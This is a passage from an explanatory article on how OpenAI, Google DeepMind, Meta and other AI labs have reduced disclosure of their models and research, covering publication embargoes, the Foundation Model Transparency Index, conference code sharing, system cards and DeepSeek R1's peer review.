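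The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its finding. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip the remaining questions once they decided a claim was late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Even a win for Musk might have changed little about what OpenAI publishes. He wanted damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, none of which would by itself have made the company disclose how it trains its models.

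Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal article that follows the case into August 2026, reports that he had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost so that he could appeal at once. The judge had not granted the request, and Musk had not yet filed an appeal. Claims about antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising were still open, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute.

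### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI partly returned to openness in August 2025, after Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history". It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows commercial use and modification.

Their model card discloses far more about architecture than the GPT-4 report did. It gives the number of layers (36 in the larger model and 24 in the smaller), the mixture-of-experts design, and the parameter counts. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. OpenAI also disclosed that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in a common training format, so at 30% to 50% utilisation the training compute was roughly 2.2 to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For GPT-4, outsiders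 could make such an estimate only from unconfirmed figures.

OpenAI said much less about the data. It described a text dataset of "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but did not give the sources, their proportions or an exact token count. It outlined the post-training without releasing the examples or rewards. A researcher can therefore run the models and study their internals, but cannot retrain them or search the data for benchmark questions. The GPT-3 paper gave a fuller account of its data, though OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private.

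Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so OpenAI ran a test on gpt-oss-120b that it hadn't needed for a model behind an API. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that the result stayed below the "High" risk level in its own safety framework.

Björkegren groups gpt-oss with Google's Gemma models as open-weight releases from labs that mainly sell closed models. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, its strongest model at the time, but withheld its weights and parameter count.

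## How did publication rules change at Google DeepMind and Meta?

Most of what outsiders know about Google's and Meta's publication rules comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. Outsiders have no archive for either company like the emails between OpenAI's founders, which document OpenAI's retreat from open publication.

### Google's 2023 instruction

Google tightened its rules a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told a quarterly meeting of its research division that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May, citing two people who knew about the meeting, and Slashdot excerpted the article in *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run the division like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. He told staff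 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

Google can't have applied the instruction literally, because two years later it could still point to hundreds of published papers. Under a literal reading, a purely theoretical result would have stayed secret forever, since it never becomes a product.

In April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind, the London lab it bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already stopped counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the investments with less immediate impact, because other parts of the business were using the lab's technology. Former employees told Sifted that it was unclear what the merger meant for researchers whose work was far from any product.

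### The 2025 review

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research by requiring several internal approvals and putting a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Summaries of the report differ on the embargo's length. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes it as at most six months, while ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?* describes it as at least six months.

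These accounts describe the parts of the review but not their exact order, so the following sequence is partly a guess:

1. The researchers finish a draft and submit it for internal review.
2. Reviewers judge whether the paper is strategic. A paper on a subject other than generative AI may escape the embargo.
3. Several people inside the company have to approve it. They consider whether it would help a competitor or make Gemini look worse than a rival model.
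4. If the paper reveals a security flaw in another company's product, DeepMind tells that company first and gives it a chance to act.
5. A strategic paper waits out the embargo before it appears. Some papers never come out.

If the six-month embargo starts at approval, a strategic paper that reviewers approve in January appears in July. Google launched Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 before the end of that year, so six months is most of the gap between flagship models. While the researchers wait, another group may publish the same idea and get the credit. According to ITdaily, one of the Financial Times's sources said that not being allowed to publish is a "career killer" for a researcher.

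The restrictions covered more than Google's own inventions. ZDNet Korea reported that DeepMind held back a paper showing that Gemini performed worse than GPT-4, and another analysing a security weakness in OpenAI's technology. People inside the lab feared that publishing the second paper would look like retaliation. The Gemini result would have given competitors nothing to copy, though it might have interested customers. Three former DeepMind scientists described this reluctance to expose Gemini's weaknesses, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

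*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. DeepMind pointed to the hundreds of papers it still published and said it released some security papers after the affected company had had time to respond. The insiders claimed that publishing on generative AI in particular had become practically impossible. Both can be true, because a lab that also works on biology and robotics can publish hundreds of papers without explaining how it trains Gemini.

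In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez quotes a current DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she also found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, so readily under the new rules. Her example is weaker than the researcher's because the reported embargo was for generative AI that competes with products like ChatGPT, and AlphaFold doesn't obviously fall under it.

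DeepMind also limits what staff can say in public. Employees in London found that their contracts forbade them to criticise the company for life, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. A Google executive said the company would not enforce the clause against former employees, and new hires' contracts no longer include the part that applies after they leave. Current staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. A researcher with such a contract might hesitate to complain publicly about a blocked paper.

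### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Zeki Data, a British data company, thinks DeepMind's publication rules may have made it less attractive to researchers. Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind's share of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa was 49%, but by 2025–26 it was only 18.6%. Zeki recorded no steeper regional drop for any major lab.

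Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused it. The ratio was high in 2023, a few months after Dean's instruction, so that first restriction had not yet had much visible effect. A starting and a finishing figure alone also can't show whether the decline sped up after the 2025 review began.

The ratio can fall because more people leave or because the company hires fewer, and it depends heavily on growth. If a company's staff grows by a fraction $g$ in a year and a fraction $e$ leaves, then it must have hired $g + e$, and

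$$\frac{\text{arrivals}}{\text{departures}} = \frac{g+e}{e} = 1 + \frac{g}{e}$$

Zeki estimates that these jobs grew by about 27% a year at DeepMind and 152% at Anthropic. If employees were equally likely to leave either company, and 10% left each year, the ratio of hires to departures would be 3.7 to 1 at DeepMind and 16.2 to 1 at Anthropic. Anthropic's actual ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, but much of the gap between the two companies could come from Anthropic's faster growth.

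Where people went is also evidence against publication rules being the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. Anthropic had told Albergotti in 2024 that it was holding back its findings on capabilities, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design secret. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish how the best models work would not have gained much by moving to either company.

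Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons. Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Staff were also frustrated at falling behind, and morale was sinking. A separate article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), describes an engineer working 60-hour weeks and a safety researcher, Alex Turner, who resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

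Still, some scientists left because of the publication rules, according to the Financial Times's sources. The rules were also part of a larger change in the work. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 authors, and 13 of them have left. For researchers like these, losing the freedom to choose their own projects may have mattered more than a six-month wait to publish. The publication rules were probably a reason for a minority of departures, and pay and stock look like better explanations for the rest.

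On 5 August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean, who had announced the 2023 instruction, left the same day to start a company with three colleagues. Some engineers feared that Google was absorbing the lab, but a spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, product managers will probably have more say over papers.

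### Meta before 2025

Meta stayed open longer. Yann LeCun co-founded its research lab, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research), in 2013. FAIR developed PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, and released vision models such as DINO.

Meta's Llama language models came with detailed papers. The February 2023 paper on the first Llama named the training datasets and gave the share of each, including 67% from Common Crawl. Meta's long report on Llama 3, published in July 2024, gave the largest model's size (405 billion parameters), training data (15.6 trillion tokens) and training compute (3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP), and described the hardware failures that interrupted training. But by then Meta described the data by type, such as code or mathematics, without naming most sources. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source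 software, rejects Meta's description of Llama as open source, partly because of the missing information on data, according to heise online's *FAIR*.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card instead of a report on that scale. It still gave the main numbers. The Maverick version uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so the $6ND$ formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But Meta disclosed much less about how it prepared the data and trained the model.

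Critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. A Meta AI executive who has since left said this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have heard this from colleagues. His account doesn't settle whether Meta trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which outsiders could check only with access to the training data.

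### FAIR's new review and LeCun's departure

FAIR was already losing people and influence. More than half of the first Llama paper's authors left Meta within months of its publication, and former employees said FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams (Fortune, 2025). Joelle Pineau, who had directed Meta's AI research since 2023, announced in April 2025 that she was stepping down (Fortune, 2025).

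In autumn 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review of FAIR's papers before publication. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Six people said that some members of the lab saw the review as a restriction on their freedom. A Meta spokesperson responded that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise online. That doesn't contradict the report, since Meta could review papers more strictly and still approve all of them. Nobody has reported a fixed embargo at FAIR like DeepMind's, or named a paper that Meta blocked.

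The change bothered LeCun enough that in September he talked to colleagues about quitting. The appointment of Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as chief scientist of Meta's new Superintelligence Labs also contributed to his thoughts of leaving, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, as PYMNTS's *LeCun’s Exit Deals a Blow to Meta’s AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* noted.

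On 19 November LeCun told staff he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). In his later interview he talked mostly about his belief that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, and about having to report to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old Meta had hired to run its frontier work. The publication review was at most one of several reasons for his departure.

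### From Llama to Muse

Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented it as the first product of a complete overhaul of the company's AI work. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta would not make the model's design or code public. People could use it through Meta's apps, but only selected partners could connect their software to it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it less accessible than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions.

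Four months later Meta partly reversed course. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model meant to run on a laptop. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day criticising American restrictions that he said benefit foreign labs. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the licence as an improvement on the "janky" ones used for the Llama models.

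Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model called Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Researchers can examine Glimmer's weights, but much of what it can do comes from Muse, whose design Meta kept private. If they find an odd behaviour in Glimmer, they can't easily tell whether it arose during distillation or was already present in Muse.

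Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days before Glimmer. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) interprets this as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. If so, Meta has a commercial reason to give away weights but no similar reason to publish its training methods.

Google mainly restricted papers. It already kept the weights of its Gemini models private, so the 2025 rules reduced the information it published without changing access to the models. Meta added a review of papers and also withheld the weights of its best model, Muse Spark, which researchers and businesses had come to expect they could download. Anyone could see on launch day that the weights were missing, but people outside DeepMind learn of a blocked paper only if someone inside tells them.

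## How much less do the labs disclose now?

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 shows how much one company stopped disclosing about its best model. To compare many companies, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton created the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. (A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, that people can adapt to many uses.) The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

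Companies' measured openness rose sharply within a year and then lost most of that gain, but much of the rise and the fall came from changes in the researchers' questions, their sample and how they collected answers. Those changes explain the large falls at OpenAI and Meta less well.

### How the index works

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The indicators fall into three groups:

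| Group | Indicators | What they cover | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the model | 34 | Training data, compute, energy, methods, cost | 9.2 |
| The model | 30 | Size, architecture, capabilities, risks, release | 13.8 |
| Its use | 36 | Users, usage rules, monitoring, accountability | 17.8 |

In spring 2025 the team contacted 23 companies. Seven of them (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports, answering each indicator in turn. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team wrote the reports from public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything the team had missed.

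Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could reply to its first score with corrections or new information, and the average score rose by almost 10 points during this process. So the final score partly depends on how much effort a company puts into answering.

Every indicator is worth one point. A company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing its training compute, although researchers learn far more about how it made the model from the compute figure. OpenAI's 35 points for its o3 model included full marks for describing safeguards available to customers and no points for compute or basic facts about the model, such as its size. The score for inputs is therefore a better guide than the total to how much a company discloses about training.

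OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. Mistral and the image company Midjourney earned none. Eight of the 13 companies scored nothing on the five indicators about the properties of their data, such as its size and the languages in it. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed train-test overlap, although 12 of them published scores on capability tests. OpenAI had given overlap figures for both GPT-3 and GPT-4. On this point, it therefore disclosed less about o3 in 2025 than it had about GPT-4 in that model's report, which critics attacked for its secrecy.

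IBM earned all 34 points on inputs and 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues take the gap between IBM and the others as a sign that low scores are mostly a company's own choice, since nothing in the market prevented IBM from disclosing everything. IBM's score does show that a large company can answer these questions, but OpenAI or Google would have much more to lose by answering them about their best models. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses that want to know what they are buying.

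### Did disclosure fall by 17 points?

The index's average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website. But the researchers scored only nine companies in both years:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
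| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores because only those reproduce the published average of 40.69. For AI21 Labs, the table gives a range because the website reports only that the company's score fell by less than 10 points.

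If $x$ is the number of points AI21 Labs lost, the average change for these nine companies is

$$\frac{31+16-5-6-2-14-29-37-x}{9}=\frac{-46-x}{9}$$

With $x$ between 1 and 9, the nine companies lost 5 to 6 points on average, about a third of the headline fall. The rest came from the change in the sample. In 2025 the researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5 points. The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged a little over 60.

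The way the team gathered information also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Company-written reports scored about twice as high as the team's in 2025, partly because a company can add facts it has never published. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the other seven companies lost only 1 to 2 points on average.

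The average decline across all nine companies is small because large gains at IBM and Writer almost cancel large losses at OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports in both years, so a change of author can't explain why their scores fell. For the four companies in the table that have built frontier models in the United States and sell them to the wider public (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta), the average score fell from about 52 to 38. This decline was smaller than the headline figure but more than twice as large as the decline across all nine companies.

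The questions changed most. Of the 100 indicators, only 9 stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. The team made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in post-training. Other indicators became easier. Companies had to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and they could earn a point for information they didn't have by naming the supplier that had it.

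The totals don't show how much harder the new questions were. Rankings are less sensitive to difficulty, and they changed a lot. Among the six companies that the index has scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. The new questions could have favoured some companies over others, but the effect would have to be large to explain this reversal.

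A safer method is to check whether a company still discloses the same fact a year later. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed 1.2 trillion training tokens and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute in 2024, but disclosed neither figure for its newer model. Meta stopped disclosing the stages of its training and the purpose of each.

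Wan and colleagues also count Meta's hardware figures as a regression. Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024, but in 2025 it reported 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips without saying how many it used. This example is weak because outsiders can estimate training compute from chip-hours but not from the number of chips alone.

Mistral's 37-point fall reflects a change of strategy. Its flagship was Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, in the 2024 index and Medium 3, a closed model, in 2025. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for inputs.

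The index itself caused at least part of the 2024 rise. That year its team asked companies to write reports for the first time, and the companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. This gain in public information depended on companies agreeing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company told the researchers that its team was too busy.

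These scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, all of which the labs have since replaced. Meta's score in particular is probably out of date. Meta earned credit for releasing Llama 4's weights, but it later withheld the weights of Muse Spark.

### Counting the labs' papers

Another way to measure openness is to count what companies publish. In July 2026, John Ioannidis and his colleagues posted a preprint on 317 AI "unicorns", private startups valued at more than $1 billion. The blog Roughly Daily quotes an article in *Science* about the preprint.

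The researchers searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints that these companies published between 1998 and 2025. They kept only those with a company researcher as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, or as last author, usually the senior researcher. This left 2,077 publications, a third of them preprints. In 2025 the startups led only about one in 1,000 AI papers.

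Of the 317 companies, 166 (52.4%) had never led a paper. The other 151 had led an average of about 14 each. The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received 39.4%.

These figures show that most valuable AI startups contribute almost nothing to the research literature, but not that the startups have become more secretive. Many may never have done research worth publishing, since a company can build a billion-dollar business by selling software that runs on someone else's model.

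OpenAI's share of citations isn't a good measure of its current openness either. Papers collect citations over many years, so the total still includes citations to work from when OpenAI described its models in detail. A full description and an empty one also add the same amount to a count of papers. The GPT-3 paper and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* would each count as one publication if both met the authorship rule.

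The study also leaves out Google and Meta, because they aren't startups. That is a large gap, since Google's researchers had written nearly one in seven of industry's AI papers and received most of the citations, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023). The startup study also leaves out blog posts and reports that companies publish only on their own websites, so it misses part of what a lab like Anthropic tells the public.

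Even a lab's formal papers are hard to count, because research databases can fail to label them as the lab's. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared 23 companies using OpenAlex, a large public database of research, which labelled only 81 works as coming from OpenAI. The researchers found another 82 after checking OpenAI's research page, which raised its citations from about 13,000 to 20,000.

OpenAI published 163 papers, the fewest of the 23 companies. So even in its more open years, it gave the field a small number of papers with a lot of detail.

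The larger labs still produce a lot of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. About one in eight of the papers was on safety or reliability. The five-year total doesn't show whether any one lab published less after 2023, or how many of the papers explain how a flagship model works.

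### Why conference papers became more open

While the leading labs were withholding more, AI research as a whole was becoming more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. About 92% of them reported experiments rather than pure theory:

| Share of experimental papers that... | 2014 | 2024 |
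|---|---|---|
| link to their code | 13% | 69% |
| use open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| do both | 11% | 64% |
| do neither | 29% | 4% |

The study covered too many papers to read by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each one for a link to code, the hardware used and several other items. They then checked a random sample of 160 papers themselves. About one in nine of the papers that Gemini had marked as sharing code did not share it, but Gemini missed few of the papers that did. An error of that size can't account for a rise from 13% to 69%.

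Coakley and colleagues didn't test whether the links to code still worked or whether the code was complete. They cite an earlier study in which Collberg and Proebsting could run the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many results another team could reproduce. In an earlier experiment, researchers had reproduced 86% of papers that shared both code and data and 33% of papers that shared only data. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% shared only data, so the estimate is

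$$0.86 \times 64\% + 0.33 \times 27\% \approx 64\%$$

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The two reproduction rates it uses come from a very small experiment, in which researchers reproduced 6 of 7 papers with code and data and 5 of 15 with data alone. With only seven papers that had both, the true rate for such papers could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The rise in reproducibility is therefore much less certain than the rise in code sharing.

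Conference rules don't seem to have caused the change. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists for authors covering their code, data and methods, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. But reporting on most items was already improving before the checklists, which didn't speed this up overall. The exception was hardware descriptions, which improved faster at every conference, especially NeurIPS.

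Some of the increase in openness could come from labs holding papers back. In a hypothetical field with 1,000 papers a year, universities write 600 and share code for 450, while companies write 400 and share code for 200. Overall, 65% of papers come with code. If the companies stop submitting the 200 papers without code, that rises to 81%, even though nobody has shared more code.

This probably explains only a small part of the real increase. The five conferences published about 140 experimental papers with code in 2014 and about 7,800 in 2024, so researchers clearly started sharing far more. But withdrawals may have affected the figures for industry. The share of papers with at least one author from a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Starting in 2018, these papers were also better documented than purely academic papers on more of the items. Coakley and colleagues suggest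 that the remaining industry papers may essentially be academic research by people with academic habits, or may describe work that no longer gives the company an advantage.

They describe the change as a decline in the number of industry papers, but their graph shows percentages. The conferences published 82% more papers in 2024 than in 2021, so the number of industry papers fell only if industry's share dropped by more than about 45%. Industry leads in documentation, but academic papers shared code more often at all five conferences in 2024.

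The two trends can coexist mainly because they concern different documents. A typical conference paper proposes a method or tests an idea, and researchers can share its code without giving away a product. Companies usually don't submit the technical reports on their flagship models to conferences, so those reports aren't among the 56,800 papers and can't lower the rate, however little they disclose. Even if every frontier lab submitted one, a few dozen reports would barely affect the rate across 12,000 papers a year.

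Researchers can also publish everything they did and still depend on a closed model. Coakley and colleagues released their code, prompts and results, but they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the papers. They had ruled out open-weight models because they didn't have enough chips to process all the papers in a reasonable time. If Google withdraws that version of Gemini, other researchers could still check the labels against the papers, but they couldn't repeat the labelling with the same model.

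## What has replaced the peer-reviewed paper?

Frontier labs now describe their flagship models in technical reports, system cards and blog posts, which they write, check and publish themselves. Peer review, by contrast, lets outsiders hold up publication until the authors have answered their questions.

| Format | Who checks it before publication | What it must contain | How someone corrects it |
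|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | Outside experts chosen by a journal or conference | Enough method and evidence to satisfy those experts | The journal publishes a correction or retraction |
| Technical report | The company | Whatever the company decides | The company posts a new version |
| System card | The company, sometimes with outside testers | What the company's safety policy promises and the law requires | The company edits the card and may list the changes |
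| Blog post | The company | Whatever the company decides | The company rewrites the page |

Referees rarely repeat an experiment, so peer review doesn't guarantee that a paper is right. But journals keep corrections attached to the article, while a company can change a document without telling readers.

Anthropic tells readers about changes to its system cards in a changelog at the front. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% and added the missing word "frontier" to its account of an earlier commitment, which covered only future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, not all such models. Anthropic (2025) also added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card after publishing it, to clarify that it still didn't train its models on their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through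 a problem before it answers.

### What a system card tells a reader

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model. Anthropic presents Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, with gains in coding, computer use and long tasks. It concluded that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend).

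Anthropic is much vaguer about how it makes its models. Its website describes the training data for Opus 4.7 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic says it deduplicated and filtered the data, and used post-training to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, a document of values. This description doesn't name any datasets or give their sizes or proportions, and Anthropic's cards don't give parameter counts or training compute. The GPT-3 paper gave all of these details except the names of some sources. For Opus 5, Anthropic also has a separate *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires.

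System cards report failures that research papers rarely covered. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company had largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions given to the model on the Claude website, and it was still working on a fix in training. The disclosure is useful to businesses that connect to the model directly, because their software doesn't use the website's instructions.

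AI labs choose which results to include in their system cards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his post *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic mentioned several tests in the model's card but withheld the results, though he agreed with the card's overall conclusion about the model's safety. OpenAI's cards are much shorter, and in *GPT 5.5* he called that model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

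### Late and missing cards

Companies have also released models before their model cards were ready. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April, saying that the first version was experimental. People could use the model for about three weeks before they could read Google's safety results.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April and said it wouldn't publish a system card, which would have described the model's risks, because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both had system cards. OpenAI did publish a page about GPT-4.1 for software developers. Afridi and colleagues report that the page gives the amount of text the model can take in at once (1,047,576 tokens), the maximum length of an answer and the tools the model can use.

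### What the referees got from DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with downloadable weights and a preprint. In September the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint and called R1 the first major language model to go through formal peer review, according to CGTN (2025).

The referees asked DeepSeek to stop describing the model in human terms and to give more technical detail, especially about data types and safety. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, the review led DeepSeek to add material on safety testing and on contamination (overlap between training and test data). A long supplement covers the data used in each stage of post-training, the training settings and the cost.

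DeepSeek put the cost of turning its existing base model into R1 at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The final run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for 80 hours, or about 41,000 chip-hours. If the whole $294,000 had paid for that run, each chip-hour would have cost about $7, well above the usual rental price, so the total probably includes earlier runs. Readers can make this calculation only because DeepSeek published the chip count, the hours and the cost.

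The referees also raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told them R1 hadn't learned by copying OpenAI models' reasoning examples. The company acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web. Peer review put DeepSeek's denial on the record, but readers can't check it because the company didn't publish the training data.

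Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He said that if companies don't share much of this process, it becomes very hard to judge whether their systems pose risks. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, questions both the review and the paper's claims about innovation and low cost. It calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

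The R1 paper had most of its influence on other researchers before its peer review ended. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Those researchers had learned the method from the preprint. Peer review added safety tests, data descriptions and a cost figure to the paper.

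### Why labs skip peer review

The labs' best argument for skipping peer review is speed. R1 took about eight months to go from preprint to journal. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 by late July, so a paper on Opus 4.6 that took as long to publish would have described a model three versions out of date. Conferences are usually faster, but they are overloaded because submissions have grown so quickly.

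Investors don't seem to mind when AI startups publish little. In Ioannidis's study of these startups, there was almost no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers, according to Herald Business.

Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but it doesn't explain why a company never submits a paper, since it can do both. DeepSeek released its preprint immediately and went through review afterwards. A lab that wants to keep its methods secret has another reason to avoid review, because referees would ask about them.

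### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

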